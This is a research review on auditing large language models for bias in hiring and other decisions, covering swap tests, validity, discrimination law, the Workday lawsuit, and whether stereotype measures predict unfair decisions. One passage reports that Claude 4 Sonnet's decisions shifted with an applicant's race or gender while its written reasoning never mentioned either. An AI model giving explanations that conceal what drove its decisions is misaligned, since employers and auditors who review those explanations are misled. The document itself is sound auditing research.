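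Meta's description includes the phrase "people from all backgrounds", which might explain the direction of the gaps. But when Karvonen and Marks deleted all such phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size. Asking the three models to reason before answering removed the race gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. Neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning for any of them. An employer could therefore review a tool's explanations and find nothing wrong even though the tool treats applicants unequally.

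Removing names may not help either. When the researchers listed membership of a college's alumni network on anonymous résumés, models favoured the historically Black institutions Howard and Morehouse over Georgetown and Emory. Prestige or location might explain part of this gap, but it shrank when the researchers altered the models' internal representation of race.

To do this, they found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates Black from white candidates, then moved the activity for every applicant to the midpoint along it. They did the same for gender. This kept the gaps below 2.5% in every scenario they tried, usually with little loss of general ability. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it.

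The tests still lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening would include. But they are a strong reason to audit a hiring tool with the employer's own prompt, because a result from a bare prompt may not hold once someone adds a paragraph about company culture.

### Ties and order

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested the pattern Lukk found in requests for charity, where models favoured some minority claimants in ratings but not in rankings. They specified their main test before collecting data, then sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

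The pattern did not appear, and none of the planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage that Lukk reported. The callback gap was 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

A result of "no significant difference" is useful only if the study could have detected a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial biases to the triage rankings and reliably detected the larger ones, but not those as small as the disputed effects. With more hiring data, they also ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest penalty Lukk found for any group. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

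The models declared a tie every time when the candidates in a ranking differed only in name, and also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Such a test gives no information about bias, because the models tie candidates whose applications are otherwise identical. The ties are therefore not evidence that the models are fair, or that they recognised a test and hid their preferences.

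Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications. Across the prompts, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models never ranked these candidates as tied. When the models were asked openly what the request was for, their answers identified it as a fairness test 2% of the time, compared with 89% for the obvious tests.

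In these rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of any demographic group, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

Forbidding ties can also distort an audit's results. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared ties in at least 94% of comparisons when the prompt allowed it. When they had to choose, they mostly picked whichever candidate came first. In comparisons with candidates with Anglo names, forced choices produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. That looks like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared once the models could declare a tie. An employer with one vacancy can't accept a tie, so the auditor should test the employer's rule for breaking ties.

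Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake in their own audit. Rewording the instructions appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but the Black and white names in that sample belonged to different applications. When the researchers matched the applications, the effect was 0.01 points. An auditor who draws a smaller sample from a balanced test has to check that the sample is still balanced.

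*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise found little or no name bias in four models, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs. The names on the résumés signalled race, ethnicity and, for Indian surnames, caste. When a model chose between two résumés, the order in which it saw them again affected its choice.

### Do the tools pick the better applicant?

A tool could pass all these tests by ignoring the résumés and choosing at random. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models could recognise the better of two candidates. They used real job advertisements to generate résumés that met every requirement, then made a weaker version by removing required qualifications or a stronger one by adding preferred qualifications. The model could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

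The table shows how often five of the models picked the better résumé. Each range covers two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and the other by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% to 93% | 97% to 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83% to 90% | 93% to 98% | 98% to 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% to 59% | 74% to 90% | 86% to 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% to 67% | 74% to 77% | 73% to 81% |
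| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% to 50% | 66% to 77% | 76% to 88% |

Most models' errors were refusals to choose. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. The rate of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average for real résumés from an online forum.

The results for Llama 3.3 70B show why an auditor needs both kinds of test. For software engineering jobs, the model declined to choose between equally qualified candidates 96% of the time, which is the right answer. But it also declined in 26% of the pairs where one candidate was clearly better, so some of its apparent fairness may come from a general tendency not to choose.

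When Castleman and colleagues forced the models to choose between equally qualified candidates, most models generally selected white men least often, but GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups. Gao and colleagues, and Karvonen and Marks, found gaps in the same direction. Recent models that show a gap in selection usually favour Black or female candidates, though the salary results show that this doesn't extend to every outcome.

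### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

United States federal law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but screens out one group at a higher rate. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact.

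Swap tests are most relevant to disparate treatment. If changing a name reliably changes the decision, the tool is responding to what the name signals. A court would still need evidence of intent, which is hard to attribute to software, so it could matter a great deal if an employer saw such a result and kept using the tool.

The law protects every group. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that members of majority groups don't face a higher standard of proof. An employer therefore can't dismiss a gap just because it favours Black or female applicants.

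The main evidence for disparate impact is selection rates among real applicants, and the four-fifths rule is a rough guide to judging them. The tool that rejects everyone with a career break would pass a swap test, but its selection-rate ratio of 0.56 could support a claim. The employer would then have to explain why the job requires an unbroken career.

Federal enforcement of disparate impact claims has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give them low priority. Applicants can still sue on their own, because the order did not repeal the disparate impact law that Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

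### Laws on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate in its category. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, does not require a swap test, and does not cover age or disability.

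Castleman and colleagues write that laws like this one require auditors to measure both validity and fairness. The New York rules are narrower, because an employer can comply without showing that its tool picks better applicants. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

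Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. These laws may face challenges because a December 2025 federal executive order created a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

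The European Union's AI Act classifies software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Developers must check their training data for possible biases, keep records, and design the software so that people can oversee it. Before selling it, they must also assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. EU equality law separately prohibits direct and indirect discrimination, which correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact.

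The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Employers should check the Act's current text for the start date, but equality law applies to them whatever that date is.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated audit that reports "pass", "investigate" or "fail" on nine measures. Most of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company. In their example, one of the borderline results was for the neutral baseline, which had no added demographic information. An employer should therefore treat a single warning from such a report as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of discrimination.

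### The Workday case

The leading US lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage and screen applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023. The court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) describes him as an African American man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's tools and received only rejections. According to the trade publication HR Dive, many came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made the decisions.

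In July 2024 the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed. It also held that a software vendor can be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024).

Judge Rita Lin allowed applicants to join the age discrimination claim as a group in May 2025. Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Lin rejected that argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reported, and in July refused to let the company appeal before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

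The ruling of 22 June 2026 concerned which additional claims could go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, set out its four parts:

- The claims under California's anti-discrimination law could proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.
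- One applicant, Jill Hughes, could argue that the tools screen out people with health problems by using indirect signs such as medical leave.
- An Asian American applicant could not add a claim of racial disparate impact, because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.
- The plaintiffs could not argue that Workday was liable for using the same tools to hire its own staff, for the same procedural reason.

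At the time of the June ruling, the judge had not yet decided whether the race, sex and disability claims against Workday could proceed as a class action. Gao and colleagues' summary is therefore too broad when it says the ruling requires Workday to face class-action claims by Black, female and older applicants. The ruling also did not find that the software discriminates. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers control their own hiring, and that it tests its products rigorously.

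The plaintiffs can't see the results of those tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The plaintiffs therefore need other evidence of how the tools affect different groups. The published audits of GPT, Claude and other models don't provide it, because none tested Workday's products.

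On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the proposed class actions and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes its main arguments. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software and that each decides which features to switch on. It also says that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the applicants who joined the age claim.

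If employers used different features in different ways, a selection rate averaged over all of them could hide a tool that discriminates at only some companies. The average could also show a gap that comes from the mix of jobs people applied for, as in the Berkeley admissions figures. To link a gap to the software, the plaintiffs need to know which tool assessed each applicant, how the employer had set it up, and what happened to the application. The hearing on the age group is due on 9 March 2027, according to Mills.

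## Does a result in one category predict the others?

If one bias score predicted the others, a company could run only the quickest test, which is usually scoring a sample of text with a classifier. Collecting decisions along with each applicant's group takes much longer. A toxicity score can't replace a stereotyping score, because toxicity classifiers miss most polite stereotypes. Researchers disagree more about whether a model that stereotypes groups will also treat them unfairly in decisions.

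### Word embeddings

The dispute began with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Many researchers tried to remove bias from embeddings because they assumed this would make the software built on them fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on hundreds of trained models.

They measured bias in the embeddings with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). In its usual form, s(t) is the average cosine similarity of a word t to a list of male words, minus its average similarity to a list of female words. To test for a stereotype about careers, the evaluator calculates

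WEAT = (sum of s(t) over career words) − (sum of s(t) over family words).

A positive score means that career words lean towards men more than family words do.

The team increased or reduced the bias in embeddings, built software on them, and compared the software's errors between groups. Some of the software identified whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". The rest detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

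No relationship held across tasks and languages. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with unfair errors in pronoun software built on word2vec embeddings, but no correlation when the software used fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, the team measured the gap between the shares of hateful tweets about men and about women that the software caught. The gap widened as WEAT rose when they had adjusted finished embeddings, but narrowed as WEAT rose when they had adjusted the training data. An engineer therefore couldn't have told from an improved WEAT score whether the software had become fairer.

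In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) replied that the two measurements often concerned different stereotypes. One WEAT list tests whether embeddings associate male words with maths and female words with the arts, while the pronoun test is about jobs. When they took their word lists from the software's own test data, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of unfairness and little or no correlation with others.

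Tests on early language models also gave mixed results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five models and found that some internal bias measures correlated strongly with bias in an occupation task, while others, including CrowS-Pairs, correlated less. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated an experiment that had found a strong correlation, but measured the internal bias on a different dataset, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). These models are far simpler than current chatbots, but the results are a good reason to distrust predictions from tests whose content differs from the application's.

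### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight current chat models with surnames that suggest social class in Chile. Earlier research on Santiago had found that upper-class surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. The study used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a check on whether a model was reacting to class or just to an unusual name.

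To measure association, the study gave each model a surname and had it divide 100 points among levels of university prestige, then among types of secondary school. The association score is the average number of points given to high-status outcomes.

To measure decisions, the study used 192 invented profiles of people seeking university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main prompts stated how much weight to give each. The models scored the same profile with an elite surname, a common surname and no name. Each model answered 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses.

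The table shows how much higher each model scored elite surnames than common ones. The last column gives the decision gap in standard deviations, so that readers can compare models whose scores vary by different amounts.

| Model | Association gap (points) | Decision gap (score points) | Standardised decision gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.052 | +0.002 |
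| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.536 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.146 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

Seven of the eight models linked elite surnames with high status significantly more than they did common surnames, and all eight did so compared with rare surnames. Their decisions barely differed between surname groups. For five models, the study showed that the standardised gap in decisions was smaller than 0.10, a limit chosen in advance. The estimates for the two GPT models were too imprecise to show this. Llama 4 Maverick had the only significant decision gap (p = 0.040), but with eight models, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time.

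Gemini shows most clearly that a model can make a strong association without using it in a decision. It had the largest association gap, but its decision gap was almost zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.32 points.

It is much less certain whether stronger associations make biased decisions more likely. Across the eight models, the correlation between the association gap and the decision gap was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction. The estimate also depends heavily on the two GPT models, whose decision gaps are the least precise. Using the standardised gaps instead of the raw ones changes the correlation to about −0.19.

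Abdullah X also found a correlation of 0.065 across 80 combinations of surname pair and model. This is evidence against a strong link, although the 80 results aren't independent because ten come from each model.

Even if the correlation of 0.201 is real, it would be of little use to a buyer choosing between two models. If both gaps followed a bell curve, the model with the weaker association would also have the smaller elite advantage about 56% of the time.

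The models' answers about status also depended on the question format. GPT-5.4 Mini showed a gap of 40.8 points when it had to answer, but when it had the option to answer that a surname was not enough to judge by, it always did. Gemini inferred a status for every elite surname and for none of the others.

The study omitted planned checks, including repeated runs and prompts in English, because spending had passed a preset limit of $6.75. Its decision gaps are also differences in average scores, which Cyberey and colleagues found can be a poor guide to who gets selected.

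### Models that pass explicit tests

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4, which looked fair. When BBQ questions gave too little information, it correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. It also treated groups about equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

The team then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with words. In the version for language models, the model reads a list of words and writes one of two group labels next to each. In one run, GPT-4 divided seven sciences and seven humanities between "boy" and "girl". "Boy" got five sciences and two humanities, and "girl" got the reverse. The score adds the stereotyped share for each group and subtracts one:

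5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means that every word followed the stereotype.

A second test asked for decisions about two people at once. For example, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each test found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Passing BBQ therefore didn't predict passing another test of stereotyping.

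Bai and colleagues also found evidence that associations predict decisions. In GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, which would raise a 50% probability to 73%.

This link is probably stronger than an auditor would find in practice. To pair each association score with a decision, the team put both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4's word choices could influence the decision that followed. The two tasks also covered the same stereotype, and the profiles gave little reason to prefer either person for either role. GPT-4 showed less bias when the team asked about one person at a time. It approved of female students studying science 91% of the time and humanities 100%.

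Training can move two measures of bias in opposite directions. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to follow human values appeared unbiased on explicit tests, but that this training increased the bias in their word associations.

### Unlearning stereotypes

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) reduced the gender stereotypes in three small open models and checked whether the models' decisions became fairer. This is a stronger design than comparing different models, which can't show whether stereotypes cause unfair decisions because the models differ in many other ways.

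The stereotype test consists of questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The stereotype gap is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, after scaling them to add up to 1. Llama 3.1 gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 0.78 and the other answer 0.22, a gap of 0.56.

The researchers trained each model to make the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely, and penalised any difference between the two probabilities. They also penalised changes in the model's behaviour on neutral prompts. The penalty for differences was essential, because an ordinary unlearning method without it raised Gemma's probability for the opposite answer to 1.000, which replaced one bias with another.

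They then trained the models on three datasets to predict who has a job (ACS Employment), who earns more than $50,000 (Adult) and who is a good credit risk (German Credit). The table shows the stereotype gap and the demographic parity difference between men and women, before and after unlearning.

| Model | Stereotype gap | ACS Employment | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
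| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

The decision gap shrank in eight of the nine cases, but usually only slightly. Llama's stereotype gap fell by 89%, while its decision gap on Adult fell by less than 2%. Its decision gap on German Credit more than doubled.

Arzaghi and colleagues also compared error rates and accuracy between men and women. Across all three measures, 23 of 27 comparisons improved. The improvement was statistically significant for selection rates and error rates (p = 0.019 for each) but not for accuracy (p = 0.089), although Arzaghi and colleagues call all three significant in one passage. The test counts only how many comparisons improved, so a tiny improvement weighs as much as a large one. The comparisons also reuse the same three models and datasets,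 so they are weaker evidence than 27 separate experiments.

Training on real records may explain why the effect was small. If more men than women in the records earn over $50,000, a model trained to predict income will learn that pattern whatever stereotypes it started with.

This explanation fits a result from a second setup, in which the language model only converted each record into numbers and a simple classifier made the prediction. The researchers also tried adding a copy of each training record with the gender switched, which weakens the link between gender and outcome in the data. For Llama on ACS Employment, the decision gap fell from 0.084 to 0.080 with the switched copies alone, 0.071 with unlearning alone, and 0.014 with both. Gemma and Phi showed the same pattern. However, combining the two methods brought no similar improvement on this dataset when the language models made the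 predictions themselves.

The study is moderate evidence that reducing stereotypes can make decisions somewhat fairer. Arzaghi and colleagues say it does not establish a direct relationship or show that a larger drop in stereotyping brings a larger gain in fairness. A control group of models given the same amount of training on unrelated questions would show how much of the gain comes from reducing stereotypes.

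### Summaries that feed a later decision

In the surname and unlearning studies, the model made the decision itself. The hiring tool also writes summaries, and biased wording in them could influence whoever reads them. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested this with nearly a million summaries of invented CVs. Four models summarised each CV under eight names, which signalled four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth evaluating the applicant's fit for the job.

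The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name. The evaluations varied more, mainly in a small share of cases. In one application for a chief executive's job, Llama credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name. A classifier that measures how active a description sounds scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90. That difference looks too large for such similar phrases, so the classifier probably exaggerates some of the variation.

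GPT-4o-mini and Gemma then scored each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, based on the CV, the full summary or only the evaluative sentence. The table uses summaries written by Gemma and shows how often the scores for the same CV under eight names differed by two points or more.

| Judge | CV | Full summary | Evaluative sentence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.4% | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| Gemma | 8.1% | 8.3% | 20.6% |

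Large differences were about 2.5 times as common with only the evaluative sentence as with the CV. The full summary was hardly worse than the CV on average. But in the tenth of cases where the evaluative sentences differed most in how active they made the applicant sound, the full summaries led to a gap of two points or more 15.2% of the time, and the CVs 7.2%.

To see whether such gaps would change decisions, Nghiem and colleagues set a pass mark and counted how often two names for the same CV fell on opposite sides of it. If k of the eight versions pass, the share of pairs that disagree is

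k(8 − k) / 28.

If six of the eight pass, for example, 12 of the 28 pairs disagree, or 43%. With a pass mark of 6, the average share of pairs that disagreed was 8.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 10.2% for Gemma when the models were given only the evaluative sentence, and 4.4% for both when they were given the full summary.

These changes did not consistently favour any group. When the judges scored CVs directly, some groups did better than others, but with the evaluative sentence alone those differences became negligible. An auditor who compared only group averages would therefore have missed that individual applicants' scores still depended on their names. Nghiem and colleagues regard this arbitrariness as a harm in itself.

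Much of the variation between summaries for different names is general instability. When changing the name made an extreme difference to the evaluative sentence, running the same name twice also did so in 72% to 88% of cases. An employer could find unstable summaries by generating each one twice, and have a person review the applicants whose summaries differ most.

Different outputs from one model can also suggest different amounts of bias. Keita and colleagues, who found that models' salary estimates favoured men, also asked the same models to recommend jobs and write a short rationale for each candidate. The models recommended management jobs only slightly more often to men. The rationales used warmer language for women, but mostly because they repeated descriptions that the researchers had put in the CVs. An auditor who read only the job lists would have missed most of the bias in pay.

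### Why the results differ

A likely explanation is that stereotypes affect decisions most when the model has little other relevant information. The prompt about the wedding and management workshops gave GPT-4 almost no relevant facts about Julia and Ben, but it had to assign each of them to one. The Chilean profiles included evidence and weights, and Gemini's scores were on average only 1.43 points from those the weights implied, which left little room for a surname to affect them. The summary experiment supports this explanation best, because the researchers varied how much the judges could read, and the name had a larger effect when the judges had fewer facts.

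The explanation has limits. Abdullah X also ran a version without the weights and found no significant elite advantage after correcting for multiple tests, perhaps because the evidence itself was still there. Karvonen and Marks gave models full CVs in their hiring audit, yet gaps appeared once the prompt described the company, so plenty of evidence about an applicant doesn't guarantee a fair decision.

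How well one result predicts another also depends on how similar the tests are. Kumar and colleagues found that a model's stereotyping score changes greatly with the task, so a model has no single score from which to predict its decisions. A test of whether a model links women with weddings may help predict who it would choose to plan an event, but probably not who it would approve for a loan.

For the hiring tool, a stereotyping test would be least informative if the tool scored applicants against fixed criteria, and more informative if a recruiter chose applicants based on one-sentence evaluations. But the judges in the summary experiment were language models, so human recruiters might react differently.

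### Does representational harm cause allocational harm?

Stereotyping could lead to allocational harm in several ways. A model may use a stereotype in its own decision, or write a biased summary that influences someone else's. A stereotype may also change what readers believe and how they later treat people, as Sweeney argued about advertisements for criminal background checks. It may also discourage the people it targets. For example, a girl who reads many stories in which every engineer is a man may never apply to study engineering. Selection rates would not show this loss, because no employer rejected her.

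The unlearning study suggests a small effect on a model's own decisions, and the surname study found almost none. *Bias in the Tails* shows that wording can affect a later judgement, but no group consistently lost out. None of these experiments tests the slower effects on beliefs and ambitions, which researchers would have to measure by following people over time.

Even a strong correlation between two categories would leave the cause uncertain. A model may learn a stereotype and an unfair decision rule from the same training text. Unfair decisions can also lead to stereotyping. If companies hire few women as engineers, people will write less about women engineers, and models trained on that text will learn the stereotype that engineers are men.

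Representational harm matters even if it never changes a decision. Abdullah X makes this point about the surname results, and Blodgett and colleagues argued for it in 2020. An applicant who reads that being a mother suits her to reception work is demeaned even if she gets the interview.

By contrast, no user reads an association that appears only in a laboratory test. Gemini's 62-point gap shows that the model could express a class stereotype, but not how often it does so in ordinary conversations.

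### What an auditor can infer

A pass or failure in one category supports only limited conclusions about the others.

| Category tested | What a pass leaves open | What a failure suggests about other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Polite stereotypes, different treatment by name, unfair decisions | The attacks may contain stereotypes, so the same texts are worth checking for them |
| Stereotyping | Stereotypes in other tasks, toxic text, unfair decisions | Decisions related to the stereotype need testing, but may be fair |
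| Counterfactual unfairness | Insults or stereotypes applied whatever the name, unequal selection through facts such as career breaks | Decisions may be unfair if someone acts on the changed output and the changes favour one group |
| Allocational harm | Offensive or stereotyped text, individual decisions that depend on a name | The tool may be responding to group signals, but differences in qualifications could also explain the gap |

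Passing a toxicity test is especially weak evidence about the other three kinds of bias. Safety training suppresses explicit hate speech and overt stereotypes, according to *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, so a low toxicity score may show only that this training worked.

A swap test supports the strongest inference when its output is itself the decision. If changing the name on a CV from Danielle to Daniel reliably gets it shortlisted more often, the tool is giving women a lower chance than men with identical CVs.

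A failure can also help an auditor decide where to look next. Bai and colleagues recommend using word associations as a first sign of a possible problem. If the hiring tool often calls women "supportive" and men "decisive", the auditor could start with the shortlists for management jobs, where that difference is most likely to matter.

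## Which tests does a given use case need?

Few tools need every test described so far. A program that returns only "approve" or "reject" can't produce toxic text, and a tool that summarises meetings doesn't make decisions such as who gets a loan. Bouchard offers a procedure for choosing tests, in which the evaluator answers a few questions about the task, the prompts and the kind of fairness the organisation wants, and the answers lead to a short list of measures.

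### The decision procedure

The evaluator starts by sorting the task into one of three types. Text generation produces free text, such as a summary or an answer to an open question. Classification assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "reject". Recommendation returns a ranked list of items.

For text generation, the evaluator always measures toxicity and stereotyping, even if no prompt mentions a group. A request to describe "a good CEO" mentions neither men nor women, but the model may still describe a man. If the prompts mention a protected attribute and the model's answers should be the same for every group, the evaluator adds a swap test.

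For classification, the evaluator checks whether the inputs concern people in protected groups. If they do, the organisation must choose between equal selection rates and equal error rates. If it chooses equal error rates, the evaluator compares false negative and false omission rates across groups for decisions that help people, and false positive and false discovery rates for decisions that punish them. When there are more than two classes, such as "approve", "refer to a person" and "reject", the evaluator compares each sensitive class with all the others combined.

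For recommendation use cases, the evaluator compares the lists that different groups receive only if the prompts mention a protected attribute and the lists should be the same across groups. Otherwise, the procedure selects no test.

### Five uses

The table applies the procedure to five common uses.

| Use | Task | Do prompts mention groups? | What should be equal? | Tests selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
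| Public chatbot | Text generation | Often | Answers to questions where the group is irrelevant | Toxicity, stereotyping, swap tests on those questions |
| Meeting summaries | Text generation | Yes, through names and pronouns | Summaries, whoever spoke | Toxicity, stereotyping, swap tests |
| Clinical advice | Text generation | Yes | Nothing, since advice may depend on the patient's sex | Toxicity, stereotyping |
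| Loan screening | Classification | Doesn't affect the choice of tests | Approval rates or error rates | Selection rates, or false positive and false discovery rates |
| Product recommendation | Recommendation | Depends on the shop | Lists, unless the products are meant for one group | Overlap and order of the lists, or no test |

Meeting summaries are the simplest case. The company can sample real meetings, and a summary shouldn't change because Daniel made a remark instead of Danielle.

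Within a single use case, swap tests can be appropriate for some attributes and questions but not others. Bouchard leaves them out for clinical guidance because patients of different sexes may need different screening. But a patient's race shouldn't affect how seriously the model takes a complaint of pain. If the model politely recommended weaker painkillers to Black patients, tests of toxicity and stereotyping would probably miss it. The evaluator should decide for each attribute and each kind of question whether the group matters, and run swap tests wherever it doesn't. The same applies to a public chatbot, because its users ask both kinds of question.

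In loan screening, the choice of error rate depends on whether the bank records a refusal or an approval as "positive". Bouchard treats a refusal as a punishment, and so compares false positive and false discovery rates. If the bank's software records an approval as positive, the evaluator needs the false negative and false omission rates instead.

The procedure never selects a swap test for classification, although the hiring audits show that one can be useful. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) applies swap tests to models that grade call-centre workers, measuring how often a judgement flips and how far the scores move on average. A lender could run the same kind of test by changing the names on loan applications.

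Which tests a product recommendation system needs depends on what the shop sells. A shop would normally want to show men and women the same laptops but different clothes. If the prompts contain a customer's past purchases but not their sex, the procedure selects no test, even though a history of buying maternity clothes makes the customer's sex fairly obvious.

Bouchard also counts ranking job candidates as recommendation, and warns that a ranking may place items associated with a protected group lower. The measures in this branch can't detect that, because they compare the lists two users receive. If every recruiter gets the same list with all the women at the bottom, the lists match. When the items are people, or products sold by people, the evaluator needs to compare how often each group appears in the top places.

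### Do prompts matter more than models?

Whether each use needs its own tests depends on how much a model's scores change with the prompts. Bouchard tested this with five models and five sets of prompts, and the earlier sections on measurement give the results. Bouchard ran each prompt 25 times in the sets with 1,000 prompts and 260 times in the set with 96 stereotyped opinions, to get about 25,000 responses for each of the 25 combinations of model and prompt set.

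The published results contradict Bouchard's conclusion that a single model's scores consistently vary more across sets of prompts than different models' scores vary on any one set. GPT-4o's toxic fraction ranges from 0.000 to 0.181 across the five sets. On the challenging prompts alone, the five models range from 0.181 to 0.645, a spread of 0.464. Only Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite has a larger spread than 0.464 across the sets.

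The table repeats this comparison for all eight measures. The last column counts the models that break the claimed rule.

| Measure | Each model's spread across prompt sets | Widest spread between models on one set | Models with a smaller spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic fraction | 0.181–0.645 | 0.464 | 4 of 5 |
| Stereotype fraction | 0.089–0.241 | 0.177 | 2 of 5 |
| Co-occurrence bias score | 0.154–0.445 | 0.257 | 3 of 5 |
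| Stereotypical associations | 0.076–0.161 | 0.101 | 2 of 5 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.336–0.402 | 0.222 | 0 of 5 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.311–0.410 | 0.297 | 0 of 5 |
| BLEU | 0.269–0.400 | 0.313 | 3 of 5 |
| Sentiment gap | 0.011–0.135 | 0.128 | 4 of 5 |

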